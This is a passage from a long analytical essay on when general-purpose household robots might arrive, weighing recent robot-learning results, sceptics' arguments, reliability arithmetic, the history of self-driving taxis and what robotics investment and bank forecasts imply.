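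Holson had expected these tasks to need a sense of force, hands with many fingers or waterproof robots, but cameras and simple pincers were enough. "I was wrong on all those counts," he wrote, as quoted in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

The robots were still far from useful. They succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and earned 72% of the points for partial progress. Rivière and Denain estimate that the robot took about five times as long as a person to use a key and about twenty times as long to fold an inside-out T-shirt. It turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that the company had trained it on those particular locks, and nobody showed it opening any others.

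Physical Intelligence also trained an ordinary vision-language model on the same new data, without π0.6's broad robot training. That model never succeeded and earned only 9% of the points. The comparison is strong evidence for the scaling camp, because the same few hours of data were far more useful for a model already trained on data from many robots.

Holson badly underestimated what a laboratory could demonstrate within months, a common risk for experts who know the obstacles well. His forecast of 15 years for home robots may still be about right, since it is about a product people can rely on.

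### The sceptics' technical case

Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that dexterity depends on touch. The skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and in an experiment he describes, a woman took about four times as long to light a match when her fingertips were numb. Companies that train robots on videos of people record none of the forces involved. Brooks adds that neural networks mastered speech and images partly because engineers already knew how to prepare sound and pictures for them, but nobody has comparable experience with touch.

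π0.7 works entirely from cameras and joint positions. Along with the results on Holson's tasks, this shows that a robot can fold shirts, spread peanut butter and wipe a window without touch sensors. But the woman with numb fingers also lit the match eventually. Slow, unreliable success is roughly what Brooks's argument would lead one to expect, and it doesn't contradict his prediction for 2036.

Amazon's Vulcan, one of the few picking robots in production, better supports his view. It has force sensors, handles items as varied as books and bags of sweets, and works at close to human speed, but it also works in a warehouse, which is far more orderly than a home. A fairer test would be to train one model with touch and one without, then time both on the tasks in Holson's list.

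The two sides agree more than they seem to about which data are unsuitable for training robots. Physical Intelligence argues that text and labelled pictures from the internet can't teach physical skill, because people don't write down how to move an arm, so it also collects robot data. It reports that robots begin to learn from human videos as its models scale, so Brooks's objection to such videos may weaken as robot datasets grow.

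Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that collecting enough robot data will take very long. In *Science Robotics* in 2025 he estimated that a person would need 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Generalist AI's collection was unusually big, but it comes to far less:

270,000 hours / 8,760 hours per year ≈ 31 years  
100,000 / 31 ≈ 3,200

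Matching the language data would take about 1,700 years at the 10,000 hours a week that Generalist AI was adding in late 2025, or about 12 years if the collection doubled in size every year. A million robots recording for eight hours a day would take less than four months, but companies would first have to sell that many robots.

The scaling camp can reply that robots don't need that much data. A model that starts from Gemma doesn't have to relearn what a fridge is, and an hour of video contains far more information than an hour of reading. The nine hours spent on most of Holson's tasks support this reply, although they produced a success rate of only 52%.

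Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell now, and letting them gather data as they work. This approach suits Ambi Robotics, the parcel-sorting company he co-founded. It also fits Rivière and Denain's finding that the robots in commercial use mostly do simple jobs for which purpose-built systems already work well. But if the variety of data matters more than its volume, as the experiments at Tsinghua and Physical Intelligence suggest, data from sorting more parcels will do little to help a robot work in a kitchen.

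Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, emphasises the robot's body. His 2008 doctoral thesis was about springs in robot legs. Motors have inertia and can't respond instantly when a foot hits the ground, so he argued for building springiness into the machine instead of leaving it all to software. The same reasoning applies to arms that bump into things. The UR5e experiment counts somewhat against a strong version of this view, because π0.7 folded shirts with heavy arms that the company found hard to control precisely. But the gripper didn't fit into the shirt sleeve, and more training would not have changed that.

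Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who for years led AI research at Meta, doubts that copying movements can produce general skill. He wants robots to have a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions so that the robot can plan for situations nobody has demonstrated. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. In 2025 he said that none of the humanoid companies knew how to make their robots smart enough to be generally useful.

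LeCun's approach has also produced results. V-JEPA 2, which he and colleagues at Meta released in June 2025, was trained on more than a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings. Robots controlled by the model picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data, succeeding in 65–80% of attempts. That success rate is impressive for so little robot data, but moving a cup is much easier than folding a shirt.

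The scaling camp has adopted part of LeCun's idea. The image generator in π0.7 is a simple world model, since it predicts how the scene should look after the next step. These images were critical to the robot's success at moving food from a microwave to a fridge after training only on the opposite task. LeCun wants a robot to compare the consequences of many possible actions, which π0.7 doesn't do. Still, anyone who forecasts slow progress because robots lack world models should allow for companies adding them.

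### Why 95% is not enough

Household jobs have many steps, and small failure rates add up. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a job of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. For 20 steps:

0.99²⁰ = 82%  
0.95²⁰ = 36%

To finish nine jobs out of ten, the robot would need to succeed at about 99.5% of its steps. A robot can therefore look competent throughout a demonstration video and still fail too many jobs to be useful.

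The formula underestimates the success rate of robots that can try again. Suppose a robot that completes each step 95% of the time notices every failure and gets one more attempt at each step. The chance of failing a step falls to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, and the whole job succeeds 95% of the time. If the robot notices only half its failures, the job succeeds 59% of the time. Learning to recognise mistakes can therefore be worth as much as learning better movements. Retrying doesn't help with a broken glass, and Rivière and Denain point out that errors in cooking often can't be undone because the food keeps cooking.

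The steps aren't independent either. A badly placed plate makes the next one harder to place, and a robot that has opened a dishwasher once will probably manage it again.

### Measuring how long a robot can work

Time between failures is easier to extrapolate than a success rate because it has no upper limit. METR uses a similar measure for AI models, the "time horizon", which is the length of tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate rather than 80%. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares time horizons across several kinds of work.

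In mathematics, science questions and programming, the time horizon was doubling every two to six months. For using a computer through its screen, the horizon was 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast, so that skill was roughly two years behind. In an earlier study of such tasks, most of the failures examined involved misplaced mouse clicks, and the plan was often sound. Household robots may have a similar weakness, and if they followed the same path, they would catch up quickly.

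Tesla's driver-assistance system was the only physical machine in the comparison with a trend, and it improved much more slowly. METR took the average distance between disengagements, when the driver takes over or the system switches off, and converted it into driving time. If disengagements occur at a constant rate, with an average of k minutes between them, the chance of driving t minutes without a disengagement is e^(−t/k). This falls to one half when t = k × ln 2, or about 0.69k. A car that averages 60 minutes between disengagements has a horizon of about 42 minutes at a 50% chance of success, but only about 6 minutes at 90%.

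Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months, which is an eightfold improvement over five years. At the seven-month doubling time that METR (2026) gives for software since 2019, the improvement over the same period would be about 380-fold. The Tesla figures come largely from owners, who may use the system mainly where they know it works, and METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead. METR also gathered scores for RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, but had no success rates for individual tasks, so it could not tell whether longer tasks were harder for the robot.

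No comparable series seems to exist for household robots, but DYNA's napkin run allows a rough estimate for a single machine. The robot failed on 0.6% of 850 napkins in 24 hours, which is about five failures, or one every 4.7 hours. But a failure on one napkin doesn't affect the next, so this result doesn't show that the robot could complete a four-hour job with many connected steps.

A robot that fails at 20% of its steps in an unfamiliar kitchen would have to cut that rate to about 0.5% to complete 20-step jobs 90% of the time without retries. That is a little over five halvings. If the rate halved every seven months, as METR's trend implies for software, the improvement would take about three years. At Tesla's pace, it would take nearly nine. Physical Intelligence has released a new model about every six months, but it hasn't published comparable failure rates for enough of them to show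 which pace is closer to its own.

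## Self-driving cars as a comparison case

Self-driving cars resemble general-purpose robots but are much further along in development. Both are heavy machines that must move safely around people in places nobody fully controls. In the 2010s, engineers, analysts and investors all predicted when self-driving cars would arrive, and most of those dates have passed.

### From a Munich van to half a million rides a week

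In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his colleagues at the Bundeswehr University Munich had a Mercedes van drive itself along an empty stretch of autobahn at up to 96 km/h. In 1995 one of their cars drove itself for about 95% of a trip from Munich to Odense, Denmark.

Progress away from motorways took longer. DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a race across the Mojave Desert in March 2004, and the best vehicle covered just over seven of the 142 miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course. In November 2007 six completed a race among other cars through the streets of a disused air base. Google hired some of the leading engineers and started its own project in 2009. In 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone in one of its cars through Austin, Texas.

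The project became the company Waymo in 2016. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, and to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) reports that Waymo operates in 15 American markets and provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, ten times as many as in May 2024. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count of at least 3,800 Waymo vehicles.

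Driverless taxis therefore became a product in 2020, but it is harder to say whether they have reached deployment at scale. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, so up to 70% of Waymo's business is in that state. Uber completed about 13.5 billion trips in 2025, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. That is roughly 500 for every ride Waymo now sells, though Uber's total includes food deliveries and trips in other countries.

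### What companies promised

| Who and when | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | Ordinary people would ride in self-driving cars within five years | Selected Phoenix residents did in 2017, with a Waymo employee at the wheel |
| Nissan, 2013 | Several affordable self-driving models by 2020 | None by 2020 |
| Ford, 2016 | Taxis without steering wheels, in high volume, in 2021 | Ford gave up the plan in 2022 |
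| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis at large scale in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise first charged for driverless rides in 2022 |
| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguar taxis in the first two years of production, enough for a million rides a day | About 3,800 vehicles of all makes and 71,000 rides a day in 2026 |

Brooks keeps a longer list of 20 predictions that senior executives had made by 2017. The deadlines for 18 have passed, and by his count none of those predictions came true. He has shown the same list for years, so he probably didn't pick the forecasts because they failed.

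Elon Musk said in 2015 that full autonomy was about three years away. In 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he promised more than a million robotaxis for 2020. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with about 30 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each. Brooks records that in October 2025 Musk announced 500 cars for Austin by the end of the year, but a month later spoke of doubling the fleet, to about 60. Musk also wanted to expand to six more metropolitan areas by the end of 2025, and reached none. Brooks wrote that in mid-2026 Tesla's taxis still had a person in the car or in a car following behind.

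The companies' dates were less accurate for scale than for the first product. A reader of the 2016 announcements who expected the public to ride without a driver in about 2020 would have been right, because Waymo offered such rides, but wrong to expect them from Ford, Nissan or Tesla, and badly wrong about the number of cars. Even Waymo, which delivered the driverless service it promised, now provides only about 7% of the daily rides it talked about in 2018.

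### Surveys and sceptics

In 2014 the journalist Lee Gomes reported a survey of about 500 specialists at a conference on automated vehicles. More than half said they would not trust a fully robotic car to take their children to school before 2030. Waymo began letting 13- to 17-year-olds ride alone in Phoenix in 2025 and now does so in eight areas, according to Infobae. Younger children still need someone with them. The specialists' date was about five years too late for teenagers in Phoenix, but it may still prove about right for younger children.

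Predictions about scale were much bolder. In 2012, experts at the engineering society IEEE predicted that up to 75% of vehicles on the road would be autonomous by 2040. The United States has roughly 280 million vehicles, so reaching 75% from Waymo's 3,800 would require the fleet to double about every 11 months for 14 years. Other companies' cars add little to that starting number so far.

From about 2013, Todd Litman, a Canadian transport analyst, took an outside view, basing his forecasts on how long earlier car technologies, such as automatic transmissions and airbags, had taken to spread. He expected self-driving cars to go on sale in the 2020s at a high price and to account for 1–4% of travel that decade. Most of his readers probably thought this pessimistic. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. If that was 70% of its driving, its yearly total is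 about 190 million miles, or 0.006% of the 3.3 trillion miles Americans drive. Unless that share grows more than a hundredfold by 2030, Litman's forecast will have been too optimistic. His reference class contained only features that carmakers could fit to any new car, whereas a driverless taxi also needs a depot, cleaners and a permit.

Steven Shladover, who had worked on automated driving at Berkeley for decades, wrote in 2016 that cars able to drive themselves in every situation would not arrive until 2075. Nobody claims to have one yet. But his date would have been 55 years too late as a forecast for driverless taxis, because those taxis only have to work on the streets their operator chooses.

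### Brooks's dates

Brooks's predictions of January 2018 set out a series of steps. All the dates are "no earlier than" dates.

| Driverless taxi service | No earlier than | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| In one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020 |
| In ten major cities | 2025 | Waymo was in ten by early 2026 |
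| In 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Waymo is in 15 markets |
| In one major city, with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off | 2032 | Waymo has offered something very like it in San Francisco since 2024 |
| On every street in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Not yet |

His dates for the number of cities have held up well. Waymo would have to more than triple its markets in 2027 to prove him wrong on the 2028 item, even though he has agreed to count services with remote human help. The first item is a closer call than he allows, because the Phoenix service opened less than three months before his date, although it was in the suburbs.

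Brooks seems to have misjudged which step would be hard. He expected taxis with fixed stops in 50 cities before taxis that could go anywhere in one city. Waymo's taxis went almost anywhere in San Francisco when the company was operating in only three cities, and it has been adding cities since. In January 2025 Brooks acknowledged that the San Francisco service looked and felt like the one he had predicted for 2032, eight years early. He did not mark the prediction wrong, because people still help the cars. In his mid-2026 review, he uses Waymo as his main example of "hemming and hawing", his category for hidden human help. He counts one fewer open prediction than his table contains, so he may already have judged this one correct.

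### Does remote help count?

Brooks lists three groups of people who support Waymo's cars. Customer agents take reports from passengers. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right. Gig workers earn around $20 each time they shut a door that a passenger left open. He argues that in 2018 everyone understood "self-driving" to mean that nobody would do any of this, and that a taxi company saves much less by removing drivers if it has to pay helpers.

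He also wrote in January that the cars were believed to need remote help "every few miles". The California figures give a much lower rate, at least for help that involves stopping. Hubbard reports 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the third quarter:

33,300,000 miles / 161,824 stops ≈ 206 miles per stop

That is about one stop in every 25 rides. Cars may also send requests for advice without stopping, so Brooks could still be right if all requests are counted. But if each stop takes two minutes of a helper's time and the cars average 15 miles an hour, one helper could look after about 400 cars, and the helper's wages would hardly affect the price of a ride.

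Average demand for remote help doesn't show how high demand gets on the worst days. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars came to more than 7,000 dark traffic signals and sent more requests for confirmation than staff could answer promptly. Cars waiting for an answer blocked junctions. A company can cheaply hire enough staff for an average day, but city officials also have to worry about days when many cars need help at once.

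Brooks's objection is partly right about the business, but using it to score his prediction changes the original criterion. In 2018 he wrote "driverless" and did not mention remote advice, which was already a familiar idea. California's rules for driverless testing, in force from April 2018, required a link to a remote operator. SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels of driving automation, also treats remote advice as compatible with level 4, in which the car does all the driving within set limits. Brooks says that level 4 means more than this.

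Rodney Brooks's better defence is that his prediction specified "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off locations from the start. He took two dozen Waymo rides in 2025 and complains that the car chooses where to collect him and rarely stops right at his house. Even so, telling a San Franciscan in 2018 not to expect this service before 2032 was bad advice.

Other specialists share his view of the label. In an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer of MIT says of Waymo, "It is not autonomous driving", and prefers the term "highly automated".

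### Miles between disengagements

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report each disengagement, the same kind of event that METR counted for Tesla. For years these reports were the only public data series that looked like a measure of capability, so people extrapolated from them.

Google's cars averaged 1,244 miles between disengagements in the 2015 report and 5,128 in the 2016 one, a fourfold improvement. American drivers have a crash that police record roughly every 500,000 miles. A forecaster in early 2017 could have asked when the series would reach that number:

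ln(500,000 / 5,128) / ln(5,128 / 1,244) ≈ 3.2 years

Extrapolating the trend in miles per disengagement to a threshold of 500,000 miles gives a date of about 2020, which is when Waymo opened its driverless service. The forecast was right by luck, because Waymo was averaging only about 29,900 miles per disengagement that year. It launched anyway because most disengagements would not have ended in a crash.

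Waymo's miles per disengagement in California rose 24-fold between 2015 and 2020. At that rate, the figure would have reached about 720,000 by 2025. Instead, it fell to about 8,000 in 2021, as Waymo greatly expanded its testing in San Francisco. In 2025 it was 19,234, according to *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* (2026), a release from the campaign group Consumer Watchdog. The figure was lower in 2025 than in 2020, while Waymo's service had grown from part of one metropolitan area to several cities.

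The series misled mainly because the reports cover only driving under testing permits. Once a company trusts its cars in a district, it moves them into commercial service and sends the test cars somewhere harder. Waymo drove 3.3 million test miles in 2025, about a tenth of what it now drives in California in a single quarter. Companies also have some discretion over what they report.

Ranking companies by miles per disengagement was no more useful. Cruise had the best figure of the large testers in 2022, at about 96,000 miles, but lost its driverless permits the following year. In 2025 Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, averaged 60,682 miles, three times Waymo's figure, but ran a far smaller service. Zoox's average was also based on only 20 disengagements.

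Paid rides have been a better guide to deployment, because companies can't raise the number by choosing easier tests. Waymo's weekly paid rides rose tenfold between May 2024 and March 2026, doubling every six or seven months. At that rate they would have passed a million by November, but Waymo still reports "more than 500,000", and Hubbard finds that California's record in September was only about 8% above the April level. Waymo withdrew from freeways between May and July after its cars drove into construction zones. This caused some of the slowdown, and a trend fitted to earlier rides would not have predicted it.

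### What the money foretold

The Brookings Institution, a think tank, counted about $80 billion invested in self-driving technology between 2014 and mid-2017. Spending on that scale made sense if large sales were a few years away, but most of the recipients still had no large sales a decade later.

Ford and Volkswagen backed Argo AI, which was worth more than $7 billion in 2020. They closed it in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Uber gave its self-driving unit to a rival, Aurora, in 2020, along with $400 million. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. In October 2023 a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. Brooks notes that the company was not entirely open about its safety problems. General Motors stopped the service within weeks and ended the project in December 2024.

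Valuations of Waymo, the eventual winner, swung just as widely. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2018 that the company was worth $175 billion and cut this to $105 billion a year later. The lowest figure came in 2020, the year the driverless service opened to the public, when outside investors reportedly paid a price that implied a valuation of about $30 billion. In February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, and in October it borrowed another $5 billion, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026).

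Company valuations were not a clear guide to the winner either. Waymo was the favourite in 2018, but in January 2021 investors valued Cruise at $30 billion, about the same as Waymo. Zoox, one of the two American companies that Brooks now thinks matter, had lost more than half its value by the time Amazon bought it in 2020.

Investors were right that driverless taxis would come, but this is weak evidence that investment is a good way to forecast technology. Their money is a large part of why the taxis came, and they have been just as keen on technologies that haven't arrived. Brooks cites a $352 million investment in the German air-taxi company Volocopter and an analysts' forecast of $1.5 billion in air-taxi revenue for 2025. In mid-2026 he could find no air-taxi service in commercial operation.

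No one has shown that driverless taxis are profitable. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion. Hong (2026) calculates in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that this is a loss of $5.50 for every dollar of revenue. The division has other businesses, so the loss isn't all Waymo's.

### How far the comparison carries

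Public driverless rides came 33 years after the Munich van, 13 years after the air-base race and 5 years after Mahan's ride. If the Berkeley towel-folding of 2010 matches the van, a comparable household robot would go on sale in 2043. If Figure's trial in 30 homes matches the air-base race, the robot would go on sale in 2039, or in 2031 if the trial matches Mahan's ride. The air-base race seems the closer match, because Mahan finished his journey without help and Figure's robots failed in 44% of trials.

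Several differences between cars and robots should push the date later. Brooks points out that a car has three controls, for steering, power and braking, while a humanoid with five-fingered hands has around 80 joints. A robot also has to touch nearly everything it works on, while a car has to avoid contact. Roads have lanes, signs and rules, and Waymo maps them before it carries passengers. Carmakers can also record, at almost no cost, how millions of drivers use the wheel and pedals, but no comparable system records the forces in people's fingers.

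Other differences favour robots. A slow wheeled robot can usually stop when it meets a situation it can't handle, and most of its mistakes might break a plate but wouldn't kill anyone. Waymo's recent trouble has been on freeways, where stopping is dangerous. California barred its driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 after three drove into a closed construction area, although nobody was hurt. Sataua reports Waymo's own estimate that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over 270 million miles. A low average crash rate was not enough to satisfy the regulator, whose permission a company selling home robots would not need.

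Stopping is not always safe for robots, though. Industrial robots have an emergency stop button that cuts power to the motors, but a walking humanoid may fall on somebody if its power is cut. A robot that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil is also dangerous. Using wheels instead of legs addresses the risk of falling but not the risk from the oil.

Robot makers may need less time than self-driving car developers did, because learning methods have improved a great deal since Google started its self-driving car project, now Waymo, in 2009. Neural networks transformed computer vision three years later. Waymo's recent pace gives this argument some support, since it added seven of its first ten cities within about a year, after more than a decade of work on the first three. But it also had billions of dollars more to spend by then, and the expansion alone doesn't show how much of the speed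 came from better software.

Remote help may matter more for household robots than it has for taxis. A company could sell a robot earlier by releasing it unfinished and having people take over when it fails, as 1X does with NEO. Waymo's cars stop for remote assistance in about 4% of rides. A robot that failed as often as Figure's did in its home trials would need human help in 44% of jobs. The helper might also have to steer the robot's hands through the whole task instead of clicking on a map.

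## Investment and market forecasts as signals

Investors in driverless cars were right that the cars would come, but many backed the wrong company or bought years too early. Robots now attract large sums too. The data firm PitchBook counted $16.3 billion for robotics and "physical AI" start-ups in the first quarter of 2026, according to Mint's *Skylark Labs in talks to raise around $150 million; eyes unicorn status*. We can't infer an arrival date from a sum like that, because an investor can sensibly back a robot that will probably fail, and can even make money from one that never works.

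### What a funding round implies about dates

Venture funds expect most of their companies to fail and a few to pay for all the rest. Suppose that a fund expects to get back 50 times its money if a robot succeeds and nothing if it fails. With a probability of success p, it breaks even when:

p × 50 = 1, so p = 2%

The fund could therefore invest while believing that the robot has almost a 98% chance of failing. A longer wait for the payoff raises the probability of success the fund needs, because the money could have earned a return elsewhere. If the fund wants 20% a year and the payoff comes after T years, the required probability is p = 1.2^T / 50.

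| Years until the payoff | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 15 | 31% |
| 20 | 77% |

The same investment makes sense for an investor who sees a 5% chance of success in 2031 and for one who sees a 31% chance in 2041. If success is more than about 21 years away, the investment doesn't make sense even for a fund that is certain of it. A funding round is therefore some evidence against very late arrival dates, but it doesn't show whether investors see a small chance of success soon or a larger chance much later.

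Investors can also profit without a working robot. Venture funds typically last about ten years and make their money by selling shares to other investors or on the stock market. SmartAsset's *Figure AI IPO* (2026) lists Figure's valuation as $2.6 billion in February 2024 and $39 billion in September 2025. On paper, investors in the earlier round made nearly 15 times their money in nineteen months, although Figure had no general-purpose robot to sell. They needed to predict what other investors would pay, which is a different skill from predicting when robots will arrive.

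Headline valuations also tend to exaggerate what investors believe a company is worth. New investors in a private company usually have the right to get their money back first if it is sold for a low price. Suppose someone pays $1 billion for a 39th of a $39 billion company, which is later sold for $10 billion. They would get about $256 million as an ordinary shareholder, but the full $1 billion with that right. In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020), Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev calculated that the reported valuations of 135 American start-ups, all above $1 billion, were on average 48% higher than their fair value.

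Competition between investors makes the signal harder to interpret. Suppose ten start-ups raise $1 billion each and only one can win a business worth $50 billion. Their investors as a group break even if there is a 20% chance that anyone wins. An observer who treated the ten rounds as ten independent votes of confidence would estimate a far higher chance. Investors may also hurry because a rival who gets the best engineers and data could shut them out, in which case the timing of their investment depends more on the rival than on when they expect the robots to arrive.

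Suppliers can also invest to build demand for their own products. IT之家's *黄仁勋焦虑 AI 需求降温，曝英伟达拟再投 10 亿美元加码人形机器人企业 Figure* relays a report that Nvidia discussed putting another $1 billion into Figure. Three customers accounted for 44% of Nvidia's sales in the six months to July, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants many more AI companies to succeed so that Nvidia depends less on a few big buyers. Nvidia could lose its whole stake in Figure and still profit from selling chips to robot companies.

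State money also lowers the break-even probability. If a government pays half the cost of an investment and leaves the investor all the gains, that probability falls from 2% to 1%. In March 2025 China announced a fund meant to mobilise about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over twenty years. Robots in Life's *The Future of Humanoid Robots*, an unsigned compilation of market data, presents this as money for humanoids, but the fund also covers fields such as quantum technology and energy storage. A state-backed AI fund is also reportedly a shareholder in AgiBot, according to Global Times' *China's robotics startup AgiBot completes new round of funding*.

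### The money raised in 2025 and 2026

Estimates of 2025 investment in humanoid start-ups range from $3.2 billion, which Robots in Life takes from Dealroom and Crunchbase, to the roughly $5 billion that McKinsey's Ani Kelkar gave in Jacobs's report. Spending has since grown quickly. City News Service's *Robotic Dreams Get Too Expensive for Investors* reports that the research firm iiMedia counted 109.2 billion yuan ($16.4 billion) across 172 deals in China's "embodied AI" sector in the first half of 2026. That sector is much wider than humanoids, so comparing these figures doesn't give a growth rate for humanoid investment.

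Some of the most valuable companies have little or nothing to sell yet. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that the company is seeking at least $1 billion. Skild AI, which also makes software for other companies' robots, is further along commercially. *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain* (Popa, 2026) reports its sales ten months after launch. Run-rate revenue is usually a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year, so one large contract can inflate it.

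| Company | Earlier valuation | Latest valuation | Commercial position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | $2.6bn, February 2024 | $39bn, September 2025 | No public accounts |
| Physical Intelligence | $5.6bn, November 2025 | $11.5bn in early 2026, about $20bn in October's talks | No revenue, according to Bloomberg's sources |
| Skild AI | $1.5bn, July 2024 | $14bn, January 2026 | Claims run-rate revenue above $100m |
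| Apptronik | $1.75bn, February 2025 | More than $5bn, February 2026 | Mercedes-Benz is both an investor and a test customer |
| AgiBot | Not known | More than 60bn yuan ($9bn), late 2026, from one unnamed source | Nearly 2bn yuan of revenue in the first half of 2026 |
| Unitree | About 61bn yuan at its issue price, August 2026 | About 266bn yuan, 6 November 2026 | 1.15bn yuan of revenue in the first half of 2026 |

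The Information reported in September 2025 that 1X wanted to raise up to $1 billion at a valuation of at least $10 billion. Younger companies can raise large sums before their products are widely used. The French start-up Genesis AI raised $500 million at a $3.5 billion valuation while testing a small number of robots with customers, and it expects wider deployment in 2027, according to UA.News' *Genesis AI raises $500 million at $3.5 billion valuation*.

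Valuations haven't all kept rising. In October 2026 Figure was seeking money at about $38 billion before the new investment, roughly the same as a year earlier. Physical Intelligence's valuation would more than triple over a similar period if its talks succeed. The difference could mean investors have become keener on software that runs on anyone's robot, but two companies are too few to show a trend. When Physical Intelligence opened its models to outside developers in October, it wrote, rather cautiously for a company raising money for general-purpose software, that robotic construction, surgery and warehouse automation would each require "an entire company".

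Unitree's listing in Shanghai on 19 August shows most clearly how unstable these prices are, because its share price is public and updated daily. Global Times' *Unitree Robotics opens 629.44% higher per share on Shanghai Stock Exchange* (2026) reports that the company raised 6.1 billion yuan by selling 40.45 million shares, about a tenth of the company, at 150.8 yuan each. That price valued Unitree at 61 billion yuan. The shares opened at 1,100 yuan (a value of 445 billion), fell to about 404 yuan (163 billion) by mid-October and had recovered to 657 yuan (266 billion) on 6 November. These swings were too large to reflect changes in Unitree's robots over the same three months.

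Professional analysts changed their views almost as sharply. JPMorgan's first report on Unitree advised investors to reduce their holdings and set a target of 300 yuan, according to World Journal's *宇樹股價1個月重摔59% 小摩估還會跌30%、喊減碼*. The bank calculated that the market price of 450 yuan was 46 times the sales per share it expected in 2027, which implies total sales of about 4 billion yuan, a little more than double those of 2025. In late October it raised its target to 995 yuan and recommended the shares. CNA's *China's Unitree Robotics shares surge over 60% in less than two weeks* reports that the upgrade followed a suggestion by Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, that a major breakthrough in AI for robots could come as soon as next year rather than taking up to a decade.

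If Wang's remark influenced JPMorgan's upgrade, the new price target was partly based on his forecast, and citing both as evidence for an early date would count the same opinion twice. Five days before the upgrade, Unitree had told the stock exchange that the technology's maturity and the demand for humanoids were uncertain. That notice probably deserves more weight than an optimistic remark by the company's founder, because a company can get into legal trouble for misleading its shareholders.

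### China's warning about a bubble

In November 2025 Li Chao, a spokeswoman for China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, warned of the risk of a bubble in humanoid robots. She said that China had more than 150 makers, over half of them start-ups or companies from other industries. She worried that very similar products would flood the market and squeeze out research. She did not predict that humanoids would fail, and the government kept supporting them.

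Investors kept spending the following year. iiMedia counted 109.2 billion yuan of investment in the first half, and Unitree went public soon after. In September 2026, The Information and Reuters reported that Chinese officials were informally slowing further listings by humanoid robot companies because of swings in Unitree's share price. According to World Journal, the securities regulator had not responded to those reports by early October.

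The warning looks more accurate for the shares of some other robot companies. City News Service reports that shares in Geekplus, a warehouse-robot maker that introduced a wheeled humanoid in 2026, fell 81% between their January peak and early November. When Yunji, which makes delivery robots for hotels, offered shares in October 2025, small investors ordered more than 5,600 times the number on offer. A year later the shares were about 72% below the offering price.

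Geekplus's business kept growing while its share price fell. Revenue rose 25% in the first half of 2026 and new orders rose 36%, though its loss widened. A forecaster who used the share price to measure progress in warehouse robots would have got the direction wrong.

### What the banks forecast

Investment banks publish the best-known forecasts of how many humanoids there will be. Their revisions show how much those numbers depend on recent news.

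| Bank | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | A $6bn market in 2035 (made in 2022) | $38bn and 1.4m robots a year (2024) | Better AI, and costs falling faster than expected |
| Morgan Stanley | 63m humanoids in the United States by 2050 (2024) | 78m there and about a billion worldwide (2025) | The share of jobs humanoids could do, with slow adoption until the mid-2030s |
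| Bank of America | 1m robots a year by 2030 (2025) | 1.2m a year by 2030 (2026) | The cost of parts roughly halving from about $35,000 |

Goldman had expected manufacturing costs to fall 15–20% a year, but they fell 40%. Robots in Life gives two dates for the resulting forecast revision, 2024 and January 2025, and presents the abandoned $6 billion forecast as Goldman's pessimistic case. Many articles repeat compilations like this, which makes the banks' forecasts look more settled than they are. The estimates that Robots in Life compiles for the 2035 market range from about $9 billion to $251 billion.

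All three banks revised their forecasts upwards, and Morgan Stanley also twice raised its forecast for China's shipments in 2026. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should revise down about as often as up, since any predictable increase should already be in the forecast. A few upward revisions could happen by chance, but they could also mean that the banks started too low or that they follow market sentiment.

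The forecasts also describe different kinds of robots. Morgan Stanley expects about 930 million of the billion humanoids it forecasts to do simple, repetitive and structured work, and only about 80 million to be in homes. Bank of America expects 3 billion by 2060, most of them in homes. Morgan Stanley could therefore be right about the number even if few of the robots were general-purpose.

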